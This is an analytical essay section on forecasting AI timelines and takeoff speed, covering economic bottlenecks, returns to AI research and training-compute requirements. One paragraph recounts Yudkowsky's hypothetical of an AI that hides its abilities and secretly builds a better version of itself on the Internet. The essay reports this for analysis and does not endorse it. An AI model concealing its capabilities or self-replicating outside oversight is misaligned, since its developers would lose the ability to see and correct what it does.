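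Suppose an economy has twenty equally important tasks, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and workers can't switch between tasks. If AI makes one task unlimited and free, output rises by about 5%. Doing the same for ten tasks doubles output, for seventeen multiplies it by nearly 7, and for nineteen multiplies it by 20, so most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

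The resulting forecasts are very cautious. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites Jones and Tonetti's forecasts that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Yet Jones accepts that AI's capabilities will keep growing very rapidly, as *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) stresses. A person can therefore believe in strong bottlenecks without having a long timeline for AGI.

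AI capability could also take off very fast despite weak links in the wider economy. AI research involves far fewer kinds of work than the economy does, and little of it is physical. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while its broader economic usefulness lags. Jones adds that weak links may hasten AI's dangers while delaying its benefits, because breaking a single link can do great harm. For example, an AI that is superhuman only at software could help a criminal hack the financial system long before AI could run a factory.

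Research has weak links of its own, which Tadepalli models by assuming that AI can do some share of research tasks and only people can do the rest. With his central elasticity of 0.61, once AI can do half of the tasks, even an unlimited supply of AI labour raises research output at most about sixfold. At 90%, the limit is about 370-fold. Part of the gain comes from people moving to the tasks that AI can't do yet.

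In this model, progress can keep accelerating without research ever becoming fully automatic, provided the human-only share shrinks quickly enough. Tadepalli varied his assumptions across the range of published estimates, including elasticities from 0 to 0.83, and got a software intelligence explosion in 49% of simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability. Learning the exact elasticity would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens. Tadepalli models whether AI labour can replace human labour, and leaves out the chips needed for experiments. His results show that human weak links may be surmountable, but don't address the chip shortage that worried Whitfill and Wu, for whom an elasticity below 1 nearly rules out an explosion.

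### Two packages of belief

The clearest case of bottlenecks affecting both forecasts is the disagreement between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, both published in April 2025. *AI 2027* described AI automating AI research and quickly becoming superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Members of both groups later co-wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk.

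They agreed on a surprising amount. All of them expected AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined more strictly than most people define AGI. Strong AGI systems would learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Until strong AGI arrives, they wrote, automating one part of AI research will leave some other part as the bottleneck, so progress will speed up only modestly. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology at all if somebody built and deployed it within a decade.

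They thought AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also expected that AI would not be making scientific discoveries independently by early 2029. That forecast already looks too cautious now that AI is solving open problems in mathematics.

| | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Main bottleneck | Research ability, until AI automates research | Feedback from the real world, and adoption |
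| Where strong AGI would come from | AI companies' own research | Long use in the world, if it comes |
| Date, as of late 2025 | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | People still better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
| Speed | Continuous, with dramatic acceleration once AI automates research | Gradual |

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI inside a laboratory, because AI has to learn from being used. They argue that self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could only put them on more roads as they became safer. New medical or social knowledge may require experiments on people, which societies won't let AI scale up rapidly. On this view, slow deployment also slows research, which delays strong AGI and prevents a sudden takeoff. They don't think AI can overcome these obstacles by redesigning itself, because the obstacles are external. But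 they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, and some can drive passably after ten or twenty hours. Self-driving cars took longer because the AI needed far more data, and future AI may need less. This is a good objection to assuming that future AI must take as long as self-driving cars did, even though a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how the world works. It is less convincing for medicine, where even an AI that learns a great deal from each patient has to wait five years to measure five-year survival.

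AI Futures Project says that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, while hospitals were still struggling with purpose-built prediction tools. More importantly, its forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and already use their latest models for their own research. Once they have superintelligence, it could help them overcome other obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

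That last step resembles Yudkowsky's position in 2021. If only superintelligence can get past the red tape, then weaker AI can't transform the economy first, and takeoff is fast by Christiano's measure. So *AI 2027* only needs to assume that bottlenecks are weak inside AI companies. Strong bottlenecks elsewhere would make the takeoff look even more abrupt.

The two groups therefore disagree about whether AI companies can develop strong AGI without long experience of the outside world, which is a narrower question than whether economic bottlenecks are weak. The belief that they can could be a shared premise, since it affects both when AGI is expected to arrive and how fast takeoff is expected to be. Narayanan has said in a discussion with Cotra that he would count it against his view if developers got AI to master messy, open-ended tasks by training mostly on games or convincing simulations.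 Such a result should make him expect both an earlier date and a faster takeoff.

But the premise doesn't account for everything in the two packages. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a meaningful idea, or that AI could far surpass the best humans at most real-world tasks. Either doubt would be a reason to expect no intelligence explosion even if bottlenecks were weak. Their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, explains why a "middle ground" between the two positions is hard to find and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. The three *AI 2027* authors agree about bottlenecks and about what happens once AI automates research, but their median dates were five years apart.

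## Could high returns to intelligence, or an easier path to AGI, be the shared premise?

Bottlenecks limit how much research AI companies can do, but takeoff speed also depends on how much progress that research yields. If each gain in AI's research ability makes the next gain easier, progress could accelerate through many small steps, without any single key insight. Forecasts of short timelines and fast takeoff might also both follow from a belief that AGI takes less computation to train than most people think.

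### Just under and just over one

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked whether an AI could keep using gains in intelligence to make further gains. For instance, it might find better algorithms and then use them to find even better ones. He thought the course of takeoff depended mainly on how much intelligence each round added.

He introduced the idea by describing the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. He had used the same example in 2008, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. If k is 0.99, one neutron leads to about 100 in total before the reaction dies out. If k is 1.01, the number of neutrons doubles every 70 generations while k stays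 there.

Fermi's team raised k by pulling a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile a little at a time. After each pull but the last, the neutron level rose and then steadied. The last pull took k to 1.0006, and the level then doubled every two minutes. When the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later, the level had grown about 16,000-fold.

The team could control this growth only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late. Without them, k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return from each round.

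Yudkowsky said he wasn't arguing that AI resembles uranium. One difference is that the neutrons had no effect on k, which the bricks and the rod determined, whereas a more intelligent AI might change its own return on the next round.

He described three cases. If k is below 1, each gain takes far more effort than the last, and millions of AIs as able as von Neumann achieve little more than one would. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, which he took to be roughly Hanson's view. If k is far above 1 and the rounds are short, the first AI to get a sustainable return improves very quickly, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing more hardware.

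He leaned towards the last case. One reason was that evolution didn't need exponentially more time for each improvement in the brains of human ancestors. Another was that people have never been able to reinvest the gains from farming, science or computers in larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. The evolutionary evidence is weak because evolution searches so differently from engineers. The second reason is better, but while it supports expecting faster progress than people have managed so far, it doesn't establish that returns stay high once the easy improvements have been made.

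When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) came back to self-improvement in their online chat, Yudkowsky imagined a company using an AI to help with a dozen experiments. The company sets the next version to work on improving itself and, excited by the result, gives it ten times as much computing power. The resulting AI realises that it should hide its abilities, and secretly builds a better version of itself elsewhere on the Internet. Yudkowsky offered this as one possibility among many, to show that an AI could have a far larger effect on the world than a very similar predecessor.

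Christiano had already argued in his 2018 essay that before an AI is great at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it. AI would therefore accelerate AI research slightly, then significantly, and only then radically. In comments from 2022, he added that k = 1 isn't an important threshold, because returns might pass it while AI still contributes so little that people hardly notice. Its contribution would then grow over several years. He expected that by the time AI had doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing something like $1 trillion a year in other fields.

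AI has so far developed in the order Christiano expected, since it helps with much of AI research but can't yet do all of it. But even if AI approaches self-improvement gradually, takeoff could still be fast if the gains compound quickly enough.

### The arithmetic of returns

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* asks whether progress could accelerate through better software alone, with a constant amount of hardware. Economists' models of innovation suggest a simple way to work this out. Let S be the quality of AI software. If S doubles because AI has become twice as cheap to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Once AI does all the research, S then grows at this proportional rate:

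$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,S^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The constant c sets the initial pace. λ measures how much a larger research force speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but λ is lower if they duplicate one another's work. β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as software improves. Progress accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1.

Suppose λ is 0.6, so that doubling the research force makes progress 1.52 times as fast. If β is 0.5, the same doubling of software also makes ideas 1.41 times as hard to find, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If β is 0.75, ideas get 1.68 times as hard to find, and the next doubling takes 11% longer. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months in both cases.

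| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 15 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 3.7 years | 8.3 years |
| Time for twenty doublings | 5.6 years | 32 years |

The two cases are on opposite sides of the threshold, but they separate slowly at first. After a thousandfold improvement in software (ten doublings), one has taken only a little over twice as long as the other. After a millionfold improvement, the difference is enormous. This slow start fits Christiano's view that crossing the threshold needn't feel like an event.

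The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply. When the difference is 0.1, as in the first case, software has to improve by a factor of ten billion before progress is ten times as fast. AI might reach physical limits long before that. When the difference is 0.4, software has to improve by a factor of only about 300.

### What researchers have estimated

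*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to assess the evidence. Its authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to run the equivalent of roughly 20 million top researchers, once AI reaches that level and provided it costs no more to run than current models. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, but even 2 million is far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ.

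Tadepalli compares his own estimate of the ratio with those of Ho and Whitfill, Davidson and Houlden, and Erdil and colleagues.

| Field | Source | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| AI efficiency, mainly the cost of running models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
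| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates favour acceleration, but only one of the ranges excludes a ratio below 1. Tadepalli's figure is almost exactly at the threshold, and it may be the most relevant because the cost of running AI determines how many AI researchers a company can have. He also calculates a separate return for the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, with a central estimate of 3.45, so he thinks efficiency is more likely than ability to hold back an explosion.

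Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assume software currently doubles every four and a half months. Under these assumptions, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as it is today.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, since it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Economists usually assume that λ can't exceed 1. If λ is 1 and the ratio is unchanged, the tenfold acceleration takes nearly two years, which is still very fast. The result is much more sensitive to the ratio, and there is no acceleration if the ratio is 0.9.

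The estimates could be wrong in either direction. They cover a period when training runs were growing rapidly, so they may credit researchers with gains that came from, or depended on, more chips. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting paper authors, and their result depends on which neighbouring fields they include. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. The model also treats a more capable AI as if it were a larger number of AIs, though many mediocre researchers may never be able to do what one brilliant researcher can.

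If λ/β is above 1, the formula gives infinite software quality at a finite date, which nobody expects. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) explains that this would require the "generation time", how long one AI takes to produce its successor, to keep shrinking. If every generation takes three months, software quality is finite at every date, however large the improvements become. If the first generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of generations fit into six months.

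Real generation times can't shrink forever. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, although companies can improve a model without retraining it from scratch. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. His argument counts more against the most extreme curves than against a fast takeoff, since software quality would still improve about 4,000-fold in a year if each generation took a month and doubled it.

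### Do high returns bring AGI sooner?

The ratio λ/β affects takeoff directly because it describes what happens once AI does the research. It affects the date of AGI only if AI helps with research before AGI arrives.

Suppose people would take six years to reach AGI without help from AI. One forecaster thinks the ratio is 1.2 and another thinks it is 0.8, as in the two cases above. If AI gives no help before AGI, both expect AGI in six years, but the first expects ten doublings of software after AGI to take 3.7 years and the second expects them to take 8.3. Now suppose AI does help. The first forecaster expects the help to compound, making research 1.5 times as fast on average until AGI, while the second expects it to be 1.25 times as fast. They now expect AGI in 4 and 4.8 years, a difference of about ten months, but their takeoff forecasts differ by more than four years.

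The effect on the date would be larger if AI could sustain its own improvement well before reaching human level. Yudkowsky thought it probably could. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, by trying an enormous number of organisms. An AI might design less cleverly than human engineers but try many more designs than they do, and it might search far more efficiently than evolution. His median guess was that self-improvement could start with an AI much more capable than a program that optimises code, but well short of a von Neumann who thinks very fast and works on many problems at once.

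He also described the opposite possibility. Mice would presumably be hopeless at designing better mice, and AI may likewise contribute little to designing better AI until it is about as good at computer science as people are. In that case, high returns to intelligence would make takeoff fast without bringing AGI any closer.

So high returns are a shared premise mainly for people who think AI becomes a useful researcher early. Even Yudkowsky, who expected both high returns and an early start, didn't derive a date from them. He listed the timing of an intelligence explosion among the things people would like to know but probably can't.

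### A lower bar for AGI

The training requirement, the amount of computation needed to train AGI, more directly affects when AGI arrives. Kokotajlo had this requirement in mind when he argued, in the comments under *Against a General Factor of Doom*, that both forecasts depend on how hard AGI is to build.

Davidson made this relationship explicit in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*. He ranked AI systems by the "effective" computation used to train them, which counts better algorithms as extra computation. His best guess was that training AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective computation as training AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks.

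If effective computation grows tenfold a year, closing a 10,000-fold gap takes four years and closing a 100-fold gap takes two. Davidson's median of about three years is shorter than four because he expected rising investment and AI's help with research to speed up that growth.

Davidson was very unsure how much more computation AI would need to go from doing a fifth of human work to doing all of it. Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten gives a range of one to nine orders of magnitude. The brains of more and less able people differ by less than a factor of ten, which suggests a small gap. But GPT-4 took about 100 times as much computation as GPT-3, and that improvement looked smaller than the step to doing all human work, which suggests a larger gap. Davidson also pointed out that people may have automated over 80% of the mental work of 1700, mostly farm work, by methods that brought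 them nowhere near AGI. AI might likewise do the first 20% of today's tasks in ways that don't extend to the rest.

A low training requirement for AGI limits how large the gap can be between AI able to do 20% of tasks and AGI. GPT-4 took roughly 10²⁴ operations, and Davidson assumed that AI able to do 20% of tasks would need at least 1,000 times as many, or 10²⁷. His median requirement for AGI, with 2020 algorithms, was 10³⁶, so the gap could be as large as a factor of a billion. Kokotajlo's was 3 × 10²⁹, which limits the gap to a factor of 300.

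If training compute grows tenfold a year, it will reach Kokotajlo's requirement five and a half years after GPT-4 and Davidson's after twelve. Their disagreement about training requirements therefore produces disagreements about both the date of AGI and the takeoff. When Kokotajlo entered his figure into Davidson's model, it projected that AI would automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, followed by a singularity in mid-2028. Davidson's own central estimate for AGI was the early 2040s.

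Davidson also published takeoff forecasts for a lower requirement of about 10³¹:

| Time from 20% of cognitive tasks to AGI | Requirement of 10³⁶ | Requirement of 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

Lowering the requirement by a factor of 100,000 brings AGI much closer but changes the takeoff forecast only moderately, because the requirement limits how large the gap can be but not how small. Someone who thinks AGI needs 10³⁶ operations could still think the gap is tiny, and would then expect AGI to arrive late and takeoff to be very fast. This premise therefore better explains why people who forecast early AGI expect a fast takeoff than why people who forecast late AGI expect a slow one.

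The model has done poorly at forecasting dates. Davidson guessed that investors would "wake up" to AI in about 2034, and only months after the report appeared, Alexander thought that was far too late. Alexander also suspected that forecasters adjust models like this until the date matches prevailing opinion. He was less suspicious of the takeoff estimate, because in 2023 there was no conventional answer for it to match.

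### A wide gap can bring AGI forward

For a given training requirement, a wider gap also brings AGI forward, as Kokotajlo mentioned, because AI able to do 20% of tasks arrives sooner and helps with research. In Davidson's model, shortening takeoff by two years without changing the requirement delays AGI by three years.

A simpler version shows how this effect works against the effect of the requirement itself. Suppose effective computation grows tenfold a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, and a hundredfold a year after that.

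| Computation for AGI, compared with today | Gap between 20% of tasks and AGI | Years until 20% of tasks | Length of takeoff | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million times more | 100 times | 4 | 1 year | 5 |
| A million times more | 10,000 times | 2 | 2 years | 4 |
| A trillion times more | 10,000 times | 8 | 2 years | 10 |
| A trillion times more | 100 million times | 4 | 4 years | 8 |

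The first two rows show two people who agree that AGI needs a million times more computation. The one who expects the faster takeoff expects AGI a year later. But nobody who accepts the lower requirement can believe in a gap of 100 million times. Only people who expect AGI in eight years or more can believe in a gap that large. Disagreement about the requirement therefore tends to pair early dates with fast takeoffs, while disagreement about the gap alone pairs early dates with slow takeoffs.

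The pattern in a survey depends on what people disagree about most. Kokotajlo thought the training requirement mattered more, and that help from early AI was too weak to reverse the overall pattern. That seems right for his disagreement with Davidson, since their estimates of the requirement differed by a factor of about three million.

### One simulation for the date and the speed

AI Futures Project's current model forecasts both AI timelines and takeoff. The first part extrapolates time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete, to estimate when AI will automate coding. AI already speeds up research during this stage. The second part estimates how quickly AI's research taste (its judgement about which experiments to run) improves, and whether that is fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. This is close to asking whether λ/β exceeds 1, except that the gain comes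 from better research taste instead of more AI researchers.

Anything that makes AI's help more valuable both brings automated coding forward and strengthens the acceleration afterwards. This partly explains why early dates go with very strong acceleration in Lifland's runs, and it doesn't involve a key insight.

Cotra describes AI capability in the project's takeoff model as growing "rapidly but smoothly". On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she compares two scenarios in which AI automates the intellectual work of science in 2028. In the fast one, AI improves its own software so quickly that it becomes vastly superhuman within months. In the slow one, the feedback loop also depends on robots and chip factories, so it takes years. Cotra uses the same date for both to make the comparison clear, but adds that people who expect the slower takeoff should probably also expect AI to automate this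 work later.

Differing definitions of AGI may hide this pattern, since Cotra thinks people who expect AGI within a year or two are more likely than others to mean a milder kind of AI.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If returns are high and AGI is close, AI should already be making a noticeable difference to AI research. Its ability to do the work is rising fast. In METR's November 2026 report, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. Earlier in the decade, the doubling time was about seven months. If the faster pace continues, public models will be able to handle tasks of between seven and eight months of full-time work by July 2028.

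Longer time horizons don't establish that AI is causing its own progress, since companies have also been using more chips. Tadepalli's central estimate is that better software accounts for 46% of the growth. People still did much of the work of improving that software.

*TasteVal* (2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, tests the skill that matters most in AI Futures Project's model. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. That efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. If it carries over to real projects, AI could get more research out of the same chips, which would ease one of the bottlenecks. But eight tasks is a small sample, and choosing experiments within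 a set task is easier than deciding which problems a laboratory should work on.

AI is doing much more of the work inside companies. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that AI wrote over 80% of approved code by May 2026. Between March and August, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%. That is close to the 32% that Kokotajlo's version of Davidson's model gave for 2026, although the two don't measure quite the same thing. GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers could solve in hours or days.

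Google DeepMind nevertheless reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind attributed one new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

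These reports conflict less than they seem to. If AI does 12% of the work and doesn't help with the rest, research goes only 14% faster, which would hardly show in a capability index. At 26% of the work, research goes 35% faster, and at 90% it goes ten times as fast. So a company could truthfully report little acceleration a year or two before its research speeds up greatly.

It could also report little acceleration because AI has taken over the parts of research that were never holding progress back. We can't tell from the October figures which explanation is right. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). OpenAI's pretraining loss also began falling much faster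 in 2026, but for reasons that may have little to do with AI systems doing research.

The evidence that AI is becoming a capable researcher is therefore much stronger than the evidence that returns are above the threshold. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains haven't yet reached the level an intelligence explosion would need, but are probably approaching it. For now, the 2026 results support early dates more than they settle what happens afterwards.

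### How fast a smooth takeoff can be

Low training requirements and high returns can together produce an early AGI and a fast takeoff, even if every step is small. In the first row of the last table, AGI arrives in five years, and takeoff from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks lasts one year. Chan and colleagues' figures imply another 17 months for progress to become ten times as fast. In total, it takes about two and a half years to go from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work to AI that improves at ten times today's pace. Unless growth had already picked up a good deal, that is too little time for world output to double over four years first, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's measure.

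Davidson's forecast came close to a fast takeoff without assuming any discontinuity. He defined a fast takeoff as a doubling of world output that takes at most a quarter as long as the previous one, and he expected some doublings to take only a third or a quarter as long. In the historical data he used, no doubling since 1100 had taken less than about 37% as long as the one before.

But smooth premises don't easily produce a takeoff of days or weeks. Christiano wrote in 2022 that extrapolating from growth models gave a reasonable chance of a fast takeoff by his measure, but a very low chance of one that takes weeks or that a small team achieves alone. Even with the high returns that Chan and colleagues use, the second doubling of software takes more than three months. Someone who expects the whole transition to take a week or less needs a further premise, such as a missing insight that can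 be applied immediately to an enormous stock of chips.
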